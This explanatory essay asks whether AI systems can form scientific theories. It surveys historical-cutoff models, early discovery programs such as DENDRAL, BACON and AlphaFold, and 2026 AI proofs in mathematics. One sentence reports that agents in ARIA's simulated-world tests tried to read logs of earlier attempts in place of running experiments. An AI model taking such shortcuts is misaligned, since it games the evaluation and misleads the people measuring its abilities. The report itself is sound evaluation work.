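The word list also makes the scores harder to interpret, because even naming a banned concept to say that it doesn't apply breaks the rules. Zhang didn't give the tasks to people, so it's unclear how many physicists would pass under the same conditions. The worlds are also more familiar than they look. For example, force proportional to speed is the textbook rule for a small object moving through a thick fluid. The results are still good evidence that two of the models can often infer rules that conflict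 with the physics they know best.

The models were much worse at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained an error, the model's review reported none. A long investigation depends on catching early mistakes, so this weakness could matter more in research than the failures at induction. Zhang's models could not run experiments, though, and in a laboratory a failed prediction would expose some of the errors.

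Agents that can run experiments may also find shortcuts. The British research funding agency ARIA (2026) tests AI systems in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In early runs, agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of running new experiments to work out the rules.

### Rediscovery with a historical cut-off

Famous discoveries make poor tests for ordinary language models because the models have read about them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how much this matters in a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model. The model had to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the underlying concepts in three historical cases and two made-up ones. It was right 87% of the time with the original names, but when the experimenters replaced them its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. It still got relativity right every time after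 the renaming, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Without relativity, its accuracy on the renamed cases was about 35%.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model with a 1911 knowledge cut-off and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review, so the model's training data could include it. The model would still have to find the field equations, which Zahavy considers largely a matter of deduction. Testing Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the "jump" would require a cut-off before the 1907 review.

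The Einstein Test is a more detailed protocol for such experiments. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure before a committee of experts chooses the discovery, which makes it harder to tailor the system to the answer. The committee assembles what people knew at the time, and the testers explain the unsolved problems without pointing out the clues that turned out to matter. Other experts act as research assistants and supply the results of any experiment feasible in the period. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

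The protocol lets the system request experiments, which is useful because choosing what to measure is part of forming a theory. But it doesn't specify how much time and computation the system may use, or how many discoveries it has to reproduce. Discoveries from different periods need different cut-offs, so testing several could require training several models.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a simpler version. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, which predates quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, which retells a feature in *Nature*, Hla told the model about phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

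The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

Even the partial success is hard to interpret. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and pre-1900 books discuss this idea at length, so the model could have taken it from them. Einstein also proposed that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency. This implies that light of a higher frequency gives the ejected electrons more energy, while brighter light of the same frequency doesn't, and neither prediction follows from the model's remark about pulses.

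The elevator prompt reveals even more because it includes the comparison that Einstein had to think of himself, so a model that then states the equivalence principle has only drawn the conclusion.

A person who knows the answer can also pick out a promising phrase from many bad ones, and so acts as the verifier. A physicist reading the same outputs in 1900 would have had little reason to prefer the remark about pulses to the others. To have formed the theory itself, the model would have had to select the idea and work out its consequences.

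### Talkie and leaks from the future

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe what they believe is the largest model trained only on historical text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It can't be used to test whether a model could discover relativity, because the theory was published well before then. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions and ideas, such as the helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. Turing's paper would be a good test of Gangloff's view that today's models can't choose which practice is worth formalising.

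Their filter let some later text through. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from books with the wrong date in the catalogue, or from modern introductions and footnotes in reprints of old ones. Newer AI systems for transcribing scanned pages make fewer mistakes than older software, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

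Training Talkie to hold a conversation created another possible leak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers, and Talkie then trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in listicles.

If a model with a 1930 cut-off mentions the United Nations, the leak is easy to notice. A leaked idea in physics may be much harder to spot, because it looks exactly like the discovery that the test is meant to detect. For example, a footnote in a modern reprint of a nineteenth-century textbook could mention that Einstein later explained the photoelectric effect with light quanta. A search for anachronistic words might catch "photon", which dates from 1926, but miss a footnote that uses only older terms.

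Levine and colleagues also tested whether models with a 1930 cut-off could learn to program in Python, which didn't exist then. They showed the models a few example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some, but every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did slightly better, but all of them did far worse than models trained on web pages, which include code.

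### Why failure by a small model settles little

The table gives each model's training compute, estimated with the 6 × N × D rule. The estimates for the two historical models assume one pass through their training text.

| Model | Parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues' orbit model | 109 million | 20 billion tokens, 25 passes | 3.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 4.4 × 10²⁰ |
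| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion active | 20 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁴ |

Nemotron was trained with about 325 times as much compute as Talkie and 15,000 times as much as Machina Mirabilis. The historical models also learned from worse text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on pages transcribed by conventional software learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning of the software's transcriptions raised this to 70%.

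The supply of old text limits how far researchers can close the gap. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. At roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, a trillion tokens would suit a model of 50 billion parameters. Training it would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, only a twentieth of Nemotron's total. Testing whether a model could come up with relativity requires an earlier cut-off, which leaves less text. It also requires German and French sources, and Talkie's text is almost all English.

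The original ChatGPT couldn't prove open conjectures, but later models can. Similarly, if a model of the original ChatGPT's ability, trained only on text from before relativity, failed to invent the theory, a more capable model might still succeed. If the relationship between compute and success estimated from exam scores held here, 15,000 times the compute would multiply a very small chance of success by only about 27, but it may not hold for such hard problems.

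Extra inference compute may not make up for the difference either. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie to follow instructions and hold conversations, but not with the reinforcement learning that lets recent models make good use of long reasoning. Developers could try to add that training with problems from old mathematics and physics textbooks, since a program can check the answers.

A better comparison would separate a lack of general ability from a failure to form new concepts. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and training compute, but trained it on text from the web. Talkie nearly matched its twin on language comprehension and numeracy but did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

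A twin would be just as useful in physics. If a twin of Machina Mirabilis trained on modern textbooks still couldn't use relativity to solve a simple problem, we would learn little from the original model's failure to invent relativity, because a model of that size couldn't use the theory even after training on it. The failure would be more informative if the twin could solve such problems. The historical model should also pass an ordinary physics exam from its own period before anyone tests whether it can go further.

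### What a fair test would need

The prompts should range from a bare list of observations to one that includes the elevator, so that researchers can measure how much help a model needs. The list should also include puzzles that led nowhere, such as N-rays, a new kind of radiation that René Blondlot reported in 1903 and that turned out not to exist. If the prompt includes only observations that led to a revolution, the experimenter has already chosen which problems are worth solving.

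A fairer test would also allow the system many long attempts with tools for calculation, then make it choose one theory to submit. A few failed answers from a chatbot can show only that its chance of success per attempt isn't high. Researchers would have to report how many attempts the system made, and how often it proposed the right idea but chose another.

Grading can be too harsh as well as too lenient. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which physicists re-examined 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found only 12 real physics errors. The rest were marked wrong because of flaws in the tests, such as ambiguous definitions and incorrect reference answers. Zhang used two language models as judges and had a human audit settle their disagreements. The audit upheld the GPT judge's verdict in 14 of 17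 disputes in Aristotle's world but in only 2 of 12 in the F = mv world, so a judge that is reliable in one world may be unreliable in another.

Graders should therefore decide in advance what counts as success and judge answers without knowing their source. They could mix the model's proposals with failed theories from the same period. The most useful criterion would be a correct consequence that wasn't in the prompt, such as the relation between the light's frequency and the electrons' energy. That would make it much harder for a vague but suggestive sentence to pass.

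Researchers could avoid the shortage of old text by testing full-sized models on discoveries made after their knowledge cut-offs, as Wolf suggested. But major new theories are rare, and parts of them often circulate in talks and draft papers before publication. Researchers can build as many invented worlds as they want, and test a large model on them without retraining it. For the test to come closer to theory formation, the world would need a law that can't be reached by a small change to a known one, and that has consequences in parts of the world the model hasn't yet observed.

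*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing AI systems both in invented worlds and with historical cut-offs. It suggests that if systems passed these tests but still found no comparable theory in present-day physics, the obstacle might lie partly in physics itself, because the remaining theories could be too complex, or impossible to test by experiment.

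## Discovery programs before language models

From the 1960s onward, researchers built programs that proposed chemical structures, mathematical concepts, physical laws and the functions of genes. The early programs were not trained on textbooks and ran on computers far weaker than today's, so compute can't explain most of what they achieved. People wrote nearly everything that went into them, which makes the sources of their abilities easier to identify. Researchers later used neural networks and more compute for similar work, though each network still did only one kind of task.

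### DENDRAL

In 1965, a Stanford team started DENDRAL, a set of programs for working out a molecule's structure from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks a compound's molecules into charged fragments and records their masses. Chemists use these masses to work out how the atoms were connected, which is hard because the same atoms can join up in many ways.

Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe three stages in *DENDRAL*. A planning program used experts' rules to infer from the spectrum which groups of atoms the molecule must or must not contain. A generator listed every structure that met those constraints, without duplicates. A testing program predicted how each candidate would break up and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the measurements. In a demonstration of the generator, a chemist entered the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and nine other constraints,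 such as the absence of methyl groups, and got 47 structures.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg devised the original method for listing molecular structures, and his colleagues extended it to molecules with rings and proved that it listed every possible structure. The team also wrote roughly 50 rules for interpreting spectra, after almost daily sessions with a specialist. Encoding this knowledge took thousands of hours.

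DENDRAL rivalled non-expert chemists on the families of compounds it had rules for. The team also ran it on the constraints from about a dozen published papers, and it often found structures other than the published one that fitted them. But further experiments showed that the chemist's structure was right in all but one case. The chemists may have used knowledge they hadn't written down.

The team briefly tried a different search, in which the program adjusted one candidate until its predicted spectrum matched the real one. This failed because a tiny change to a molecule can completely change its spectrum. DENDRAL could identify a good answer, but a bad answer's score was no help in improving it. TTT-Discover has the same difficulty with problems where only a complete solution earns credit.

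Lindsay and colleagues argue that a system's competence comes mainly from specific knowledge, and that a system with such knowledge needs only a simple method of inference. Most AI researchers of the 1960s favored general reasoning methods instead. DENDRAL is good evidence that knowledge can make up for weak reasoning and very little compute, though its creators acknowledge that one success doesn't settle which approach is better.

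A second program, Meta-DENDRAL, tried to infer the rules themselves. *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, explains that the program received spectra of known molecules and looked for patterns in how they broke. A molecule with b bonds has 2^b − 1 possible sets of broken bonds, which is over a million for 20 bonds. To limit the search, the program dropped any line of explanation that required a fragment missing from the spectrum. It later found new rules for a family of steroids, and the team published those rules in 1976.

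The designers had fixed how the program described molecules and which basic events it could consider, such as a bond breaking or a hydrogen atom moving. Buchanan and colleagues say that it postulated no new theoretical entities. Its rules were new to chemists but, like Kepler's law, related quantities that the designers had already defined.

### The Automated Mathematician

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), from 1976, searched for interesting concepts without a target to match. It started with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging which were interesting. In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat reported that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic, as well as theorems such as unique factorisation.

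AM stored each concept as a small LISP program and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting the requirement that the first items match leaves a program that tests whether two lists have the same length.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces AM's next steps. One heuristic looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical, and found it by replacing every item with the symbol T. A list of five Ts could then stand for the number five. AM later found that some factorisations consist of just two numbers, which led it to the primes. When it restricted addition to primes, the sums covered the even numbers, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

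That chain is impressive and satisfies part of the definition of theory formation, because the primes were not among the starting concepts. But mathematicians already knew the results, and Lenat did some of the interpreting, such as giving the name "Numbers" to the lists of Ts that AM had produced.

AM then stopped finding much of interest. Lenat first thought this was because it lacked new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, so he tried to make it discover heuristics in the same way as concepts. The heuristics it produced were almost always useless. Lenat concluded in *EURISKO* that AM had worked because LISP is closely related to mathematics. A small change to a short LISP program often gives another meaningful mathematical function, but a small change to a heuristic, which was a large block of code, usually gives nonsense.

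For AM's successor, EURISKO, Lenat designed a language that split each heuristic into dozens of small labelled parts, so that changing the parts usually produced meaningful heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown came to see the choice of representation as crucial to forming theories.

Haase found a more specific fault in the heuristic that produced numbers. It could recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists, and its output was a string of identical symbols with no structure left to analyse, so the heuristic was useful only once. He argues that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if it can build further concepts from its new ones.

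Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from a controlled test. EURISKO changed much more than the language, and in 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish why it succeeded and failed. If Haase is right, more compute would probably not have prevented its failure.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

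Pat Langley's BACON programs, which he began in the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. Three of their rules are enough to find Kepler's third law:

- If a quantity is constant, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, calculate their product.

The table shows the rules applied to three made-up planets. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, and P is its orbital period.

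| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program calculates D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies D²/P by D/P to get D³/P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states. The discovery takes nine multiplications and divisions, not counting the comparisons.

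The obvious objection is that people had already done the hard part by choosing the two columns. A planet also has a brightness, a colour and a path across the sky, and nothing in the data shows that distance and period are the pair to compare. Astronomers of Kepler's time couldn't observe distance from the Sun directly. They calculated it from angles, using Copernicus's Sun-centred arrangement, so the table already depended on a major change in theory. The made-up planets also obey the law exactly, and critics have shown that the figures used in BACON's tests don't match the data Kepler had.

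An experiment with people supports the objection. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes giving 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. Kepler first tried to relate the planets' periods to their distances in 1596 and didn't find the law until 1618. The participants had the advantage of modern algebra, but much of the difference probably comes from their being given the right two columns of numbers.

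Later versions needed less help, though people still chose the variables. According to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, that version could define new terms, combine the results of several experiments and ignore irrelevant variables. It also rediscovered the ideal gas law. According to lecture notes from Cardiff University, BACON started with pressure p, volume V, temperature T and the amount of gas n. By holding some constant while varying others, it could find that pV/nT never changes.

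### Adam and its yeast experiments

DENDRAL and BACON worked on data that people gave them. Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King's team described in 2009, ran its own experiments. It looked for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists think baker's yeast has but have not matched to a gene.

Adam had a logical model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. For each orphan enzyme, Adam searched databases of known genes and proteins for yeast genes that might encode it. To test a candidate gene, Adam grew a yeast strain without that gene, added chemicals that the missing enzyme should affect, and compared the strain's growth with that of normal yeast. It could start more than a thousand of these experiments a day.

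Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its experiments supported 12 hypotheses that had no previous evidence, at the usual 5% significance level. King's team then tested three genes' proteins directly and confirmed that all three do what Adam had proposed. Six other hypotheses were already in the scientific literature but missing from Adam's database. These gave the team an accidental check on the robot's experiments, which reached significance for five of the six.

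The new knowledge was real but modest, as the team acknowledged. Every hypothesis had the form "this gene encodes that enzyme", which people had supplied. The University of Cambridge credits the biologists Stephen Oliver and Pınar Pir with helping to build the metabolic model and designing the basic format of the experiments. They also worked out why human scientists had missed the genes. Adam's distinctive strength was its laboratory, which let it test its hypotheses by experiment instead of comparing them with a known answer.

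### SciNet and AlphaFold

In 2020, physicists at ETH Zurich published SciNet, a neural network that addressed the step BACON's designers had skipped. Its data were simulated weekly observations of the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, covering Copernicus's lifetime. It had to use one week's directions to predict those of the following weeks.

SciNet first compressed the two directions into two internal numbers. Each week it could only add a constant to each number, and it then converted the numbers back into directions. Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes slows down, stops and moves backwards, so its direction doesn't change by a constant amount each week. But seen from the Sun, the Earth advances by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°, if both move steadily in circles. After training, the two internal numbers corresponded to combinations of these Sun-centred angles.

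The network found a Sun-centred description that no one had given it. However, the physicists had required the hidden quantities to change at a constant rate, and had simulated orbits for which such quantities exist. They also had to recognise what the two numbers meant. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network, which missed the force law, had no constant-rate requirement. The two networks had different tasks, but the contrast fits the finding in *From Kepler to Newton* that such design choices matter.

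DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved a problem of much greater practical value, predicting the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. Measuring that shape can take months or years. In a 2020 competition, teams predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team.

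AlphaFold's training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971 and held about 170,000 structures by then. AlphaFold also used large databases of related protein sequences from different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues about the shape. DeepMind designed the network specifically to predict protein shapes. For example, it keeps a description of each pair of amino acids and updates these descriptions three at a time, because the distances between any three points have to form a triangle.

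DeepMind trained the network for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that comes to roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Another group later built a trainable copy, OpenFold, and found that it generalised surprisingly well even when they severely limited the size and variety of its training set. The network's performance therefore depended heavily on its architecture as well as its data.

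AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but provides no theory of how the protein reaches it. It doesn't show which parts fold first or which forces matter most, and DeepMind said it had not validated the system for predicting the effects of mutations. A theory of folding should also cover those questions, as Newton's theory covered the tides. Biologists could use the predictions without such a theory, so AlphaFold is a clear case of a major scientific advance that didn't require theory formation.

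### Krenn's quantum experiments

The physicist Mario Krenn's programs design experiments in quantum optics. The first, MELVIN (2016), had a toolbox of standard parts such as mirrors, beam splitters and crystals that emit pairs of photons. It combined parts at random, calculated the quantum state each arrangement would produce, and kept the arrangements that met a stated goal. It also added useful combinations to its toolbox so it could reuse them, as Haase recommended. MELVIN found designs for entangled states that Krenn's group had not known how to make, and physicists later built some of the designs.

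One solution puzzled the group because it seemed to produce more entanglement than its parts should allow. They eventually understood that it overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from. The idea came from a 1991 experiment, but the group saw that it was much more general and developed it into a new way of producing entanglement.

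They then found that graphs could describe such experiments. Each detector is a point, and each source of photon pairs is a line between the two detectors that its photons reach. Take four detectors, a, b, c and d. Suppose sources ab and cd emit photons in state 0, and sources ac and bd emit photons in state 1. All four detectors can each receive one photon in two ways, from ab and cd together or from ac and bd together. Quantum mechanics adds the two possibilities, which gives the entangled state

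|0000⟩ + |1111⟩

(leaving out a constant factor).

The graphs also explained some of the program's failures. A theorem shows that, unless some possibilities cancel out, a state of this kind can have at most three terms with four photons and only two with six or more. Searching longer among arrangements without such cancellation could not have found states with more terms.

Krenn's later program, Theseus (2021), searches these graphs instead of lists of parts. It starts with all possible lines, adjusts their strengths to approach the target state, and removes the lines it doesn't need. It is much faster than earlier methods and leaves diagrams simple enough for people to interpret. The earlier program had produced a surprising example, physicists had formed the concept that explained it, and that concept gave Theseus a better space to search.

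### How far the comparison carries over to general models

AM, which worked in set theory and arithmetic, ran on a type of mid-1970s computer that carried out roughly a million instructions a second, so an hour's run took at most a few billion instructions. A language model the size of Nemotron uses about 110 billion operations to write one token, more than AM used in an hour. Training AlphaFold took about 1/2,200 of the computation used to train Nemotron.

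These comparisons show that a system can produce new scientific results with little compute if people give it a suitable representation, good data and a way to check its answers. They can't show how much the results would have improved with more compute, because compute hardly varied within each project and everything else changed along with it between projects. People also remember the projects that worked, and those tended to be on problems that suited a small program. AlphaFold's moderate compute was still necessary, since nobody could have trained it on DENDRAL's computer.

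General models differ from the older programs most in where their representation comes from. In 1993, Lindsay and colleagues saw little promise in using a program that generates English sentences as a source of hypotheses, because there are far too many grammatical sentences and the obvious ways of generating them ignore meaning. Training a language model overcomes much of this problem by making sensible sentences far more probable than nonsense. The model also learns many of the facts and rules of thumb that DENDRAL's team took thousands of hours to encode. Training compute can replace some of the work that people did for the older programs, so the record of those programs doesn't count against the idea that compute drives research ability in general models.

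The early discovery programs are also evidence against treating compute as a complete explanation of research ability. A language model gets its representation from text that people wrote, including the notation and concepts of each science, just as BACON got its table of data from Copernicus's successors. The need to check results carries over even more directly. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve still depend on scoring programs that people write, though an agent can sometimes write its own simulator or test, which none of the early programs could do. In a field with no reliable test, a general model may propose better hypotheses than DENDRAL's rules could, but somebody still has to run the experiments, as Adam's robots did.

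## Case reports from mathematics and cryptography

A computer can check a mathematical proof on its own if the proof is written in a formal language, whereas Adam needed a laboratory to test its hypotheses about yeast. Between May and December 2026, AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The people involved described, in varying detail, which model they used, how long it ran and how much they helped it.

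### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On an ordinary square grid, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. A longer distance works better. Because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², most points of a large grid have 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in even more ways raise the total to

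n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement. Mathematicians wrote many papers on the question but, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts, made little progress.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to OpenAI (2026), the model proved that for infinitely many n there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but the exponent 0.014 doesn't shrink as n grows.

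OpenAI gave a collection of Erdős's problems to a general-purpose reasoning model. The company says it hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built a procedure around it to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

The proof generalises the grid trick, which depends on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi. In the Gaussian integers, 5 and 13 each split into two factors (for example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)), which is why their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in more than one way. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have richer symmetries. It used two established tools, infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew both tools well but hadn't expected them to apply to distances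 in the plane.

Opinions differ on how original the proof is. The number theorist Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". A column published by the Mathematical Association of America credits the model mainly with assuming that Erdős was wrong and then trying known approaches until one worked. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, takes a middle position and thinks the proof introduced small new abstractions. Nobody disputes which tools the proof uses, so the disagreement is mostly about whether moving them to a new field counts as a new idea. Gangloff does list connecting distant fields among the sources of mathematical ideas.

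If the models succeeded mainly through persistence, their success rate should rise steeply with inference compute. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of inference compute, which makes this result the best controlled of the year's famous ones. But OpenAI chose the problem for this test because a model had already solved it, so the success rates may be weak evidence about problems the models failed to solve.

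### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The official wording has four versions, and a proof of any one settles the problem. Versions A and B are that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, and versions C and D are that some flow breaks down under a smooth outside force.

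OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof of statements C and D of the official problem description. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model than the one the agents used, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and checking it.

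Generating 130 billion output tokens with a model of Nemotron's size would take about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 4,200 times the compute of the zeta run and about 1/460 of the compute used to train Nemotron. OpenAI's internal model may be much larger, and the estimate again leaves out the text the agents read.

OpenAI's staff also gave the agents a good deal of direction. They assigned different versions of the problem to separate groups and asked the agents to try some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents proved in about 50 hours that Euler flows can blow up without outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. Later they used OpenAI's Codex to collect the most useful insights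 from each group and pass them to the others.

OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. Because training and inference compute both increased, the final result can't show which mattered more.

### The dispute over the method

OpenAI started this effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had been working together privately, using several language models, including OpenAI's.

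Buckmaster and Alpöge were extending a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Terence Tao (2026) explains it, the method starts with an existing flow and adds small, localised ripples. The flow amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate, and then a finer set is added. The ripples barely affect the larger flow, which makes the construction easier to control. Earlier versions needed a rough outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth for several equations, including Euler's, but had not solved the full Navier–Stokes problem.

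Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had found out about the pair's progress and then adopted their method. Buckmaster also wrote that he hadn't seen OpenAI's proof, didn't know whether the company had used his data, and wasn't accusing anyone. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by an entirely different method. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but OpenAI describes the proofs as significantly different.

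Buckmaster was suspicious partly because OpenAI used an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else working on that route. OpenAI staff had also told him that their work started on the unforced problem. But versions C and D of the official problem include a force, and OpenAI says it suggested those versions to some groups of agents. The agents could also read a cached copy of the internet, so they could have found the main idea in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work.

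Training data is harder to exclude as a source. Buckmaster had put the pair's drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. *Live Science* reported in September that, according to OpenAI, Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That would exclude the most important drafts, because the pair made their main progress in August. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

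Whichever account is right, the agents benefited from human work that token counts don't include. That work includes the rumour, which suggested that a famous problem was within reach. OpenAI responded by generating about 300 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and the other problems it tried.

### Blowup without a force

Blowup is harder to prove without an outside force, because the mathematician cannot design a force that helps the flow break down. Buckmaster and Alpöge released such a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations on 20 November. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released one for the Euler equations. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports heavy use of AI in both proofs. Both proofs have versions in Lean.

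The Navier–Stokes proof follows a route that experts had expected to work. It uses a flow that is approximately "discretely self-similar", meaning that it keeps repeating its own pattern at smaller scales. Suppose that each stage is half the size of the one before. The equations then require speeds to double and the time taken to fall to a quarter. If the first stage lasts one second, infinitely many stages take only

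1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds,

by which time the speed has passed every limit. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a computer construct an approximate flow of this kind, then used rigorous estimates to prove that an exact solution exists close to it.

The overall plan was already familiar, so the achievement was mainly in carrying it out. That could still have required many smaller new ideas. Tao says the pair have more work to do to turn the argument into a proper paper.

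### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as the Navier–Stokes proof. He had worked with an internal version of Claude, and a timeline that Claude compiled for him begins on 6 October, about six weeks before the release. By his account, he chose the overall approach, and Claude outpaced him towards the end. He also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof relies on.

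His starting point was a simpler setting in which polynomials replace whole numbers and where mathematicians had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis decades before. One proof there, by Sergei Stepanov, bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that vanishes at all of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes m times at each of N solutions, then mN ≤ d, so

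N ≤ d/m.

With d = 1,000 and m = 10, for example, there are at most 100 solutions. The proof works because m can be large.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing several times at one point. Alpöge's proof gets a similar effect from theta lifts, an established operation that turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift substitutes for vanishing one more time. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that will most astonish other mathematicians.

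On this account, a person supplied the analogy and Claude supplied at least one surprising step in making it work. The account is weak evidence for exactly how to divide the credit, because it comes from one participant, who works for the company that developed Claude. But it does suggest that Claude is unlikely to have produced the proof from the problem statement alone.

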